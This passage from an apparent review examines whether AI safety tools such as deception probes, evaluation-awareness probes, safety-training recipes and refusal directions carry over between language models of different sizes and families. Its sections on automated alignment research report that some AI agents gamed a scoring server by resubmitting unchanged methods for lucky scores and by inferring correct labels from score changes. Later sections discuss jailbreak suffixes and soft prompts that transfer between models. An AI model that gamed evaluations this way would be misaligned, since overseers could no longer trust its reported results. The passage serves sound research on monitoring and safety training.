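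Several choices make this trend less certain. Chaudhary and colleagues measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5, so a probe that ranks prompts backwards, at 0.3, counts as much as one at 0.7. With 400 prompts divided equally between the classes, a useless probe's AUROC would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.03 by chance. Picking the best layer increases that difference, especially in larger models, which usually have more layers to pick from. Chaudhary and colleagues also excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, from the main analysis because of suspected contamination with test data.

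*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied nearly the same method to more model sizes per family and found no general power law. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Family | AUROC from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B) | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
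| Llama 3.2 (1B, 3B) | 0.873, 0.694 |

The 1B Llama had the highest score, but when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test, it was right in only 51% of its usable answers. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test prompts and found none, which weakens the case for leaving out Qwen. Manek's results rule out a law that holds for every model family, but they don't overturn the trend within Gemma 3, because Manek tested Gemma 2.

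The best layer also moved, from the last few layers in the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models to the first few in the 14B and 32B ones, so a team that reused the small model's relative depth could miss the large model's best layer. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models represent the test context more abstractly, which makes it available earlier. At least for the 14B model, it seems more likely that the probe detected differences in which words the prompts contain. The probe's best result apparently came from the input to the first layer, where each token's activation depends only on the token itself, so a probe there can't detect any understanding of the context.

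### Separating a changed model from changed data

The researchers built the evaluation-awareness probes on one dataset and tested them on another, so the data changed as well as the model. A low score on the larger model might therefore mean only that the probe generalises badly to new data.

Deception probes can fail on new datasets even when the model stays the same. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained a standard deception probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets with the same model. Its average AUROC was 0.689, and on one dataset it was 0.374, worse than guessing. Probes trained on each dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.874 and 0.706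 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance, while probes trained on those datasets reached 0.87–0.95. If either team had also changed the model, they could easily have blamed that change for these failures.

Researchers can separate the causes by testing one probe in four conditions, combining the old and new models with the old and new data. For example, Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict correct maths solutions using problems from the MATH dataset, and also tested them on easier problems from GSM8K. The table gives average AUROCs.

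| | Old data (MATH) | New data (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Model the probe was trained on | 0.818 | 0.753 |
| Different model | 0.780 | 0.705 |

Changing the model alone lowered the AUROC by 0.038, and changing the data alone lowered it by 0.065. Changing both lowered it by 0.113, from 0.818 to 0.705, which is slightly more than the sum of the two. A team that saw only the combined drop might try to improve the translation, though more varied training data would probably help more.

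Nyoma's results show a similar pattern. Changing only the model family gave an average AUROC of 0.933, changing only how lies were elicited gave 0.873, and changing both gave 0.821.

The four-way test can't show whether a failed probe was fixable on the new model. To find out, researchers also need to train a probe on the new model and the new data. If that probe fails too, the information may be missing from the activations, or at least not readable by a linear probe.

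Keeping the data fixed is also hard when a probe monitors a model's own replies, because a new model writes new replies. In Bakker and Louizos's BeaverTails test, the AUROC of transferred probes fell to 0.630 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.575 on GPT-OSS-20B. But only 1.0–4.8% of the newer models' replies were unsafe, so these scores rest on very few positive examples, and the replies had changed along with the models. Researchers can instead run the old model's replies through the new model, which keeps the text identical. For deception, this is an imperfect substitute because a model reading another model's lie may not have the same activations as one telling its own.

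## Carrying over a training method

To carry over a training method, a team tunes the data, settings and loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) on a small model, then repeats the training on a larger one. This resembles retraining a probe at each size, but unlike a probe, the training changes the model and can damage its other abilities.

Tuning on a small model can save a lot of compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each attempt on a small model about half an hour on one chip. When they searched for recipes directly on a 72-billion-parameter model, they reserved 96 chips for a week and scored 227 attempts. That is about 71 chip-hours per attempt, or about 140 times as much, though the chips were probably not training the whole time.

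Their work and an earlier Anthropic project, both from 2026, are the main evidence on whether such recipes work on larger models. In both projects, AI agents searched for recipes on small models, and researchers then tried some of those recipes on larger models. The earlier project's recipe produced no measurable gain, while the later project's recipes worked for all ten problems tested.

### Weak-to-strong training and the performance gap recovered

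The earlier project was about weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. Burns and colleagues introduced this task in 2023, using the weak model to represent people who must supervise future AI systems more capable than themselves. Their strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the possible gain when predicting which chat answers people prefer. Anthropic's agents later worked on this same prediction task.

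The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the score of the same strong model trained on correct labels. Like the ratio of a transferred effect to a native one, it is unreliable when the gap is small. If the teacher scores 58%, the student 73% and the ceiling is 78%, the PGR is 0.75, and an error of 2 points in the student's score changes it by 0.1. With a teacher at 58% and a ceiling of 63%, the same error would change it by 0.4.

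PGR describes only one teacher and one student, so a high PGR does not mean that a recipe will carry over to a larger model. To test transfer, researchers have to repeat the recipe with a larger student. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports such a test, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen as the teacher. With a 7-billion-parameter student, the proposed recipe beat plain training on the teacher's labels in all four subject areas. With a 14-billion-parameter student from the same family, it did worse than plain training in two of the four, by 1.8 and 1.4 points. These differences are small and may be partly noise, but a team that chose between the recipes on the 7B model could easily have chosen the wrong one for the 14B.

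### Nine agents and a 4-billion-parameter student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, small models chosen partly to keep each training run under two hours. The agents proposed their own ideas, trained models, shared findings and code, and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. They tuned their methods on one task, predicting which of two chat replies people prefer.

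Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with about 800 combined hours of work that cost roughly $18,000. A PGR of 0.97 means the student was almost as accurate as the same model trained on correct labels.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test data also guided their search. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, and some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but choosing the best of many honest submissions also favours lucky ones.

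Tests on new tasks are better evidence. Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat task and applied them to judging maths and coding solutions. They retuned only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, gives the best method's PGR as 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which is still double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's untrained judgments, which were much weaker for code. These tests used new data but the same models, so they are little evidence of whether the methods work on larger models.

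### The attempt on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the full report shows that it was a different method, with a PGR of 0.78 on the small student. The result is therefore not direct evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

The method corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them:

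1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it prefers each reply.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example. The estimate uses the teacher's confidence, the strength and consistency of the strong model's preferences, and whether the two models agree.
3. Combine the strong model's preference with the teacher's label, using Bayes' rule, to get the probability that each reply is the better one.
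4. Train the strong model on these probabilities, then use its new predictions to correct the labels again. Repeat this step once.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this. The probability that A is better is then

(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

so the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model had given A only a 51% chance, the result would be about 0.41, and the teacher's choice would stand. The method can therefore correct many labels only if the strong model has fairly clear preferences before training.

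The method apparently did not carry over to Sonnet 4. The best configuration improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which is within the noise, and Wen and colleagues found that the model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels much. They had asked it only for a single-letter answer, A or B. They suspect that letting it reason first, or comparing the probabilities it assigns to longer continuations, would have revealed clearer preferences. If so, the failure came from how they questioned the model and might not be a basic limit of the method.

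This explanation is plausible, especially since reliance on the student's untrained judgments also seems to have caused the failure on code. But they did not try the richer ways of asking, which would have tested it. Anthropic adds that the trial covered only one idea and the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and datasets they work with. A single failed trial is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A team could at least check for the first problem before training by measuring the larger model's preferences on a few hundred examples.

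Testing on small models can also lead researchers to discard methods that would work on larger ones. Methods that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones.

### Ten safety problems on larger open models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten safety problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each problem, they chose a small model with plenty of room to improve, and five agents tried recipe after recipe on it. The agents could not train on benchmark data or on text from a larger model. The score on each benchmark was the share of the safety gap closed:

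gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) ÷ (1 − untrained score)

Here "untrained" means the released model before the agents' recipe was applied, although its developer had already trained it to follow instructions. This measure differs from PGR because its upper limit is a perfect score rather than the score the model could reach with correct labels, so the 0.97 from the earlier project can't be compared with any figure here.

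The agents tuned each recipe on three to five benchmarks, and its overall score was the geometric mean of its scores on them. If a recipe closed 90%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 52%, but the geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.05)^(1/3) = 0.30, or 30%. If performance on just one benchmark did not improve, the recipe's overall score was zero. This makes it hard to get a high score by exploiting a single benchmark.

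The work on deception shows what these recipes contain. The small model, Gemma 2 2B, answers many factual questions correctly but contradicts those answers under pressure, for instance when a user offers a tip for the answer they want. The best recipe first records the model's own answers to neutral questions, then adds pressure to the questions and trains the model to give the same answers. It also trains the model to correct a false statement planted in a text and to accept a true one in an otherwise identical text, so that the model does not learn to contradict everything. Further examples preserve its ability to follow ordinary instructions. The dataset has roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples, and no other model writes any of the answers. When the recipe is run on a larger model, that model can generate its own answers, so part of the data adapts to it.

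For the test on larger models, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose, from the leading recipes for each problem, the one that did best on a benchmark withheld from the agents. The table's figures come from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the original version of their report. The third column shows how much of the gap the winning recipe closed on the benchmarks used for tuning, and the last shows the ratio of the models' nominal sizes.

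| Problem | Small model | Gap closed on small model | Larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |
| Deception | Gemma 2 2B | 82% | Gemma 2 9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 67% | Olmo 3 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | Olmo 3 7B | 60% | Phi-4 14B | 2 |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 57% | Phi-4 14B | 3.7 |
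| Power seeking | Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | Phi-4 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 3 7B | 39% | Phi-4 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 |

For all ten problems, the gains on the withheld benchmarks persisted on the larger models. Four of the pairs cross model families, including the one with the largest size ratio, so these recipes evidently don't depend on a shared family. But the size ratios are modest. Armstrong and colleagues, by comparison, translated a refusal direction to a model about 70 times as large as its source. The ratio for the Gemma models is also smaller than it looks, because their exact parameter counts differ by a factor of only 3.5.

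Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose the recipes partly by their results on the withheld benchmarks, so those results could slightly overstate how well the recipes work. They did not use Petri, an automated audit, to choose anything. In Petri, one AI system invents scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour, talks to the model for up to five turns and rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (worst). The trained larger models did at least as well as the untrained ones in these audits.

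A training recipe can improve benchmark results a lot but audit results only modestly. In three-turn audits of the small Gemma, the deception recipe lowered the score from 7.5 to 5.7, closing only 28% of the gap to a perfect score of 1, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The two measures agreed much better for prompt injection on the small Qwen, where the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, closing 86% of the gap, compared with 79% on the benchmarks.

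Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared each larger model before and after training with a recipe tuned on a small model. They did not compare that recipe with one tuned directly on the larger model, the comparison that would matter most for choosing a proxy. We therefore know that tuning on the small model helped, but not how much better tuning on the larger model would have been.

### The cost to other abilities

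The agents' recipes had to pass tests of general knowledge, grade-school maths and instruction following. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the August work that the recipes improved safety without degrading capabilities, but the detailed results do not fully support this. On the small models, instruction-following scores fell for all ten recipes, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12.0 points. The reward-hacking recipe also lowered the maths score by 10 points.

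The recipes passed because each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a recipe failed only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. In the later version of the report, Chen, Wen and Kirchner claim only that the recipes "largely" preserve general capability. A team that repeats one of them on a larger model should measure these drops again with more questions, since the larger model could lose more or less capability than the small one.

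Excessive refusal is another possible drawback. In a week-long search directly on GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring recipe got 48.0 on a combined safety measure, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best recipe that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 recipes that failed the checks, 69 did so at least partly because they increased unnecessary refusals. If the search had ignored harmless requests, it would have chosen a much worse assistant because of its higher safety score.

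### Overfitting to the proxy

A search overfits to its proxy when it finds improvements that exist only on the data, models or measurements it used. The simplest cause is noise. Suppose 150 recipes are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The top-scoring recipe would then typically look about 8 points better than it is. The agents in the August project sometimes exploited this noise. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

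Testing the winner on fresh questions removes this kind of error, but a recipe can also fit real patterns that occur only in the tuning data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this by having agents tune against a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning recipe closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). But it closed 69.4% on a fourth, InjecAgent, which was the withheld benchmark in the main experiment. If the researchers had checked only InjecAgent, they would have concluded that the recipe generalised well.

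They repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams of agents, each tuning against a different benchmark. Every team made progress on its own benchmark, but its winning recipe changed the average score on the benchmarks the team had not used by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that tuning against several benchmarks at once matters a great deal.

Testing on withheld data does not always reveal that a method relies on a pattern in the dataset. In the April project, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so a model could judge solutions without learning anything from its teacher. Wen and colleagues report that ideas exploiting such patterns also did well on the harder problems set aside to test generalisation, because those problems shared the patterns. They recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

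Raising a benchmark score further can also bring little real benefit. For deception, Chen, Wen and Kirchner audited four recipes from different points in the ranking. The middle recipe had an audit score of 5.4 and the winner 5.7, so moving from the middle of the ranking to the top brought no detectable improvement. For prompt injection, 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement came by the middle of the ranking. Four recipes per problem are too few to show exactly where the benefit levels off, but a team might do better to test several good recipes on the larger model than to keep perfecting one on the small model.

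All of these tests varied the data and kept the model fixed. There is less direct evidence of overfitting to a particular model, although the weaker results with a 14-billion-parameter student and the failure on Sonnet 4 are consistent with it. Tuning on two or three small models from different families would probably reduce this risk, just as using several benchmarks reduces overfitting to one of them. Running more small-scale experiments is not enough, however. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research can contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.

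### A weaker researcher working on the target itself

In the August project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 reduce all ten safety problems together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is not evidence about small proxies, because Sonnet 5 was working on the early Opus 4.8 itself.

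Sonnet 5 tested every dataset on the Opus model, so its findings did not have to carry over from a small model. The experiment shows that a slightly weaker AI researcher can improve a stronger model when it can observe the results directly. The two models are close in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

The 65% may also overstate how close Sonnet 5 came to matching Anthropic's own training, because Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to choose its data and the final comparison also used Petri. Anthropic's training also has to address many problems besides these ten. Still, the result suggests a sensible alternative to using a proxy. If each trial needs only a few thousand examples, a team with access to the large model may be able to run dozens of trials on it.

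### Why the two projects had different outcomes

The April and August projects differ in several ways that could explain why one recipe failed to carry over and ten succeeded.

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on | One chat dataset | Three to five benchmarks per problem |
| Models used for tuning | 0.5B teacher, 4B student | 2B to 7B |
| Larger models | Claude Sonnet 4 | Open models of 4B to 14B |
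| Recipes tried on a larger model | 1 | 10 |
| How researchers chose the recipe | One of several leading methods | Best of the leaders on a withheld benchmark |
| Result | +0.5 points, within noise | Gains on all ten withheld benchmarks |

The breadth of the tuning data is probably one important difference. The August experiments with single benchmarks show that narrow tuning can produce recipes that fail even on the same model. But the best April method did well on maths after tuning only on chat, so narrow tuning doesn't always stop a recipe from generalising.

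The recipes also depended on different abilities in the larger model. The label-correction method worked only if the model already had clear preferences about which reply was better, and the researchers could not bring these out in Sonnet 4. The deception recipe required the model to know simple facts and state them when asked neutrally. A larger model of the same kind will usually do this at least as well. Recipes that depend on common abilities should be easier to carry over than those that depend on a strong signal of a particular kind. Dependence on a particular signal seems the most likely explanation for the Sonnet 4 result, because it matches what Wen and colleagues observed when they tried the method.

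The size difference between the models may matter too. The August recipes moved between open models whose sizes differed by less than a factor of five. The April recipe moved from a 4-billion-parameter open model to Sonnet 4, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. The training data and training system also differed, so the failure can't be attributed to size alone.

Finally, the August recipes may have had an easier test. Each only had to improve on an unmodified released model, and the researchers had selected the small models because they still had plenty of room to improve. The April project also ran only one trial on Sonnet 4. Even if half of its methods would have worked on that model, a single trial would have failed half the time.

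Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. The first would repeat the April method on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student, to test a larger size without changing the developer or the training system. The second would repeat the August recipes on a 70-billion-parameter model and compare them with recipes tuned directly on that model. This would show whether the gains hold across a larger increase in size and how much a team loses by tuning on the small model.

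## What transfer and its failure show about shared representations

Refusal directions have worked after translation between five model families, while suffixes tuned on one size of Llama 2 failed on another. These results don't establish that the models share a representation of refusal, or that they differ in how they represent whatever the suffixes exploit, partly because "sharing a representation" can mean several things. Two models might contain the same information, treat the same inputs as similar, use the information in the same way, or store it in the same coordinates.

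### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) makes the boldest claim of this kind, proposing that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and models should recover the reality behind both as they grow and learn more tasks. If this is right, moving vectors and probes between models should get easier as models improve.

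On one definition, two models share a representation if they agree on which inputs are similar. They can do this without using the same coordinates, so even perfect convergence would not guarantee that a vector copied from one model works in the other.

Huh and colleagues' best evidence is that more capable models resemble each other more. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations than the weaker ones did. They also gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models, and counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models.

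"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple ones. The paper also proves that, under one kind of training, image and text models learn the same similarities between things in the world if images and text each contain all the information about it. Real captions leave out most of what is in an image, so the proof doesn't apply directly.

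The highest score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16, meaning that about 1.6 of every ten neighbours matched. About 0.1 of every ten would match by chance, so the agreement is real, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

### Re-measurements in 2026

Some ways of measuring similarity make larger models look more alike than they are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that certain scores rise with the number of values in each activation vector, even when those values are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Models with more layers allow more comparisons, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. There are 288 comparisons between models with 12 and 24 layers,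 and 3,200 between models with 40 and 80.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and counted only similarity above what 95% of the shuffled searches produced. They tested 204 pairs of language and vision models. One of their measures was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities in two models. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall geometry of the representations.

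The neighbour result depends on the size of the collection searched. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) kept the original 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items. The share of matching neighbours between an image model and a text model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it fell much less between two image models or two text models. In a small collection, the closest match to a photo of a car may be any other car. In a large one, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the text model finds a caption about the same make of car. Agreement stayed stable when the neighbourhoods were enlarged in proportion to the collection. Image and text models therefore seem to share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

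Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when their ability is measured with tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues for newer models with clean, informative captions, so poor captions may explain part of the plateau. Even then, image and text models agree with each other much less than models of the same kind do.

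*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that only neighbourhoods converge. It links all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of connections, and finds that image and text models also agree on this larger structure more than chance predicts. But the models agree less well on distances. With a loose requirement that distances match, 85.6% of the neighbour agreement remained, compared with 5.8% under a strict one, where a 1% mismatch removes most of a neighbour's weight. Both figures are about what we would expect if the distances typically differed by around 16%, so the strict result is less dramatic than it sounds. More importantly, the trend towards closer agreement in larger models faded as the requirement became stricter.

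Size may not be the main cause of convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that the representations of a text model with 109 million parameters matched those of vision models more closely than the representations of language models 660 times its size did. The smaller model was trained with a different objective from the larger ones.

These critiques mostly compare images with text, so they do little to weaken the claim that language models resemble each other, and that claim matters more for moving safety tools between language models. When Koepke and colleagues gave the same captions to six language models, the models' rankings of which captions in a category were most alike correlated at 0.94–0.98. Some of this agreement may be superficial, because almost any model will represent captions that share many words as similar. *Scale,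 Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by comparing models on paraphrases and on text without normal word meaning or sentence structure, and concludes that broad readings of the hypothesis need qualification.

### Why a copied vector can point the wrong way

Gupta and colleagues argue that changes to inputs can transfer between models, but changes to activations will transfer only if the two models' geometries are aligned.

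A numerical version of their two toy networks shows why. Suppose the hidden layer of network A holds two numbers, and the next layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 1, then adds the results. If an input produces the hidden values (3, 1), the output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7.

To build network B, we rotate A's hidden layer by 90 degrees, which turns any (a, b) into (−b, a). We rotate the next layer's weights in the same way, which undoes the effect on the output. For the same input, B's hidden layer holds (−1, 3), its weights are (−1, 2), and its output is 1 + 6 = 7. The two networks give the same output for every input, but they can respond differently to the same change in the hidden layer.

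| Change | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| A new input that gives A's hidden layer the values (4, 1) | 9 | 9 |
| Add (2, 1) to the hidden layer | 12 | 7 |
| Add (−1, 2) to the hidden layer | 7 | 12 |

The vector (2, 1) is the most effective of its length for A, but it has no effect on B. If we had rotated the layer by 180 degrees instead, the same vector would have lowered B's output by 5. Rotating the vector along with the network gives (−1, 2), which has the same effect on B as the original had on A.

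In two dimensions, a copied vector could easily keep some of its effect by luck. In 2,304 dimensions with a random rotation, the chance that the most effective vector keeps even 10% of its effect, in either direction, is at most about one in 50,000 according to Gupta and colleagues' formula.

The activations in a real language model can also be rotated without changing what the model computes. Before a layer uses an activation, the model normalises it, which in many models means dividing it by its length. A rotation leaves the length unchanged, so the next layer's weights can undo it. Stretching the activations along one axis would change some lengths more than others, and no fixed set of weights could undo that. Murphy and Brostow conclude in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that what a model computes determines the angles between its internal directions but not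 its choice of axes. However, normalisation doesn't guarantee that two independently trained models will have the same angles.

### Experiments with inputs and activations

Gupta and colleagues first tested their argument on ten image classifiers that had the same design and training images and differed only in their random starting parameters. Small pixel changes that fooled one classifier fooled the others about as often or slightly less often. Changes to the hidden layers fooled the original classifier but rarely worked on the others, though some first-layer changes did. Tuning a change on several classifiers at once made no clear difference. So even identical training data is not enough to give networks the same coordinates.

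Researchers tuned soft prompts on eight language models in three groups. Models within a group had activations of equal length, so the tuned vectors could be copied directly between them. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on another. By contrast, text suffixes tuned on two models that accept both images and text sometimes transferred very well to 14 others, although success rates ranged from 0 to 100%. The suffix results don't show that inputs usually transfer.

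Gupta and colleagues then tested 13 closely related versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama, made by training it further on three datasets and saving it at intervals. Soft prompts copied from one version to another often worked as well as they did on the version they came from. The table compares the two groups of models, using their activations on 100 ordinary texts.

| | Average cosine similarity | CKA | Copied soft prompts |
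|---|---|---|---|
| Related Llama versions | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Often worked |
| Independently developed models | Below 0.05 | About 0.4 to 0.99 | Almost never worked |

Cosine similarity depends on the coordinates, while CKA ignores rotations, so independent models with a CKA of 0.99 and a cosine similarity near zero look like networks A and B. But that CKA may be misleading, because it comes from 100 texts and activations with thousands of dimensions. Gröger and colleagues found that even unrelated activations can get high scores under these conditions.

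These results also warrant caution because the soft prompts varied a lot in strength between runs, even on the models they were tuned on. And because the Llama versions share their ancestry and most of what they learned, as well as their coordinates, the experiment can't show that the coordinates alone made copying possible.

### What a working map shows

Independent models rarely share coordinates, so researchers fit maps between them, like the ones Bello and colleagues used. A successful map shows that a linear formula can predict the relevant part of the target model's activations from the source model's, at least on text similar to the text used to fit the map. This similarity mattered a lot for refusal.

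The two geometries need not be alike before the fitting. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues, 2026) compared how image models represent the same astronomical objects in pictures from two surveys. Only 2.2% of nearest neighbours matched directly, but an affine map raised this to 4.2%. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve nearest neighbours, so the map must have altered the geometry, mainly by stretching some directions more than others. The improvement grew with model size in all five model families. Larger models might therefore become easier to translate between without becoming much more alike. This test used image models, so it is only suggestive for language models.

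Predicting an activation also doesn't guarantee that the target model can use the prediction. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained small nonlinear networks to predict one model's activations from another's. For three pairs of models, the prediction identified the right question out of 20 in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance.

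Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the predicted activations into the target model and checked which question its output most resembled. With Qwen2-0.5B as the source and Phi-3-mini as the target, the closest match was the correct question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted activation came from a different question. With Mistral-7B as the target, the closest match was never the correct question, even though the predictions were just as accurate.

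Steering is better evidence than prediction because it shows that the translated vector changes the target's behavior. But two models can respond to a vector for the same concept and still use that concept differently. Murphy and Brostow tested this with their word-steering vectors on 56 source-target pairs from different families. They fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and tried it on 300 others. They also recorded the side effects on other words, since pushing a model towards "river" should make "lake" more likely too.

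The side effects of a rotated vector had a rank correlation of 0.72–0.78 with those of the target's own vector. This was 92% of the correlation achieved with the best linear map, so a rotation transfers most of what a linear map can. However, when each model was steered with its own vector for the same word, the two models' side effects had a correlation of only 0.44–0.45. Rotation evidently gave roughly the right direction in the target, but steering along that direction had different side effects there than in the source model. A translated refusal direction could likewise change refusals as intended but affect honesty, for example, quite differently than in the source model.

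Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds in advance for when a concept counts as shared. They called sharing strong if a translated probe or steering vector kept at least 80% of the native performance, and weak if it kept less than 50%. Under these rules, nine of their 12 source-target pairs were inconclusive.

### What a transferred suffix shows

Networks A and B respond identically to every change in their inputs, no matter how we rotate B's hidden layer. A suffix that works on two models is therefore evidence that they respond similarly to strange text, but little evidence about their internal geometry. Koepke and colleagues also cite work showing that models can behave alike even when their representations are misaligned.

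Shared training data could explain the similar behaviour. If two models learned from web pages in which a certain kind of text usually comes before a direct answer, the same string might make both comply. Shared post-training could also explain it, as Zou and colleagues suspected for Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training copies of one base model to imitate different assistants, then doing the same with a second base model pretrained on different text. If post-training is the main cause, suffixes should transfer best between copies that imitate the same assistant, even when their base models differ. If pretraining data matters more, suffixes should transfer best between copies of the same base model.

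### Why transfer can fail when the concept is shared

The rotated network shows that copying can fail even when two models contain the same information and use it in exactly the same way. A translated vector can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether the models share the concept.

Transfer may fail because the intervention uses the wrong layer or strength. Cárdenas Piepereit inserted activations at only one depth, for example, so the failures with Mistral-7B might not occur at other layers.

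When a suffix fails to transfer, the target's safety training is an obvious alternative explanation to a difference in representations. Two models might recognise harmful requests in the same way, but the second might have had more training to refuse them. A suffix just strong enough to work on the first model would then fail on the second.

Native baselines can rule out some of these explanations. If the target's own vector fails as well, the failed transfer is not evidence about whether the two models share a representation. If a probe trained on the target still succeeds, the target has the information, though it may not use that information to control the behaviour.

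### Observations that separate the explanations

Copying an intervention from one model to another without a map between their representations tests whether the two models use the same coordinates. This mostly works between models with a common ancestor, so it is good for detecting closely related models. But it is a poor test of whether two models share a concept, because they may represent the same concept in different coordinates.

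Transfer between models trained on different data can show whether overlapping training data explains their shared representations. Most language models learn from overlapping web text, so transfer between them can't show this, least of all within one family, as in Vitenko's experiments with Qwen3. Murphy and Brostow made a much better comparison between 23 language models and 19 image classifiers that had never seen text and had learned only to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. A rotation fitted on some of the category names also translated vectors for other categories between the models, in both directions and for all 437 pairs. The translated vectors raised the odds of the intended category or word about 20-fold, while a rotation fitted on mismatched names had almost no effect.

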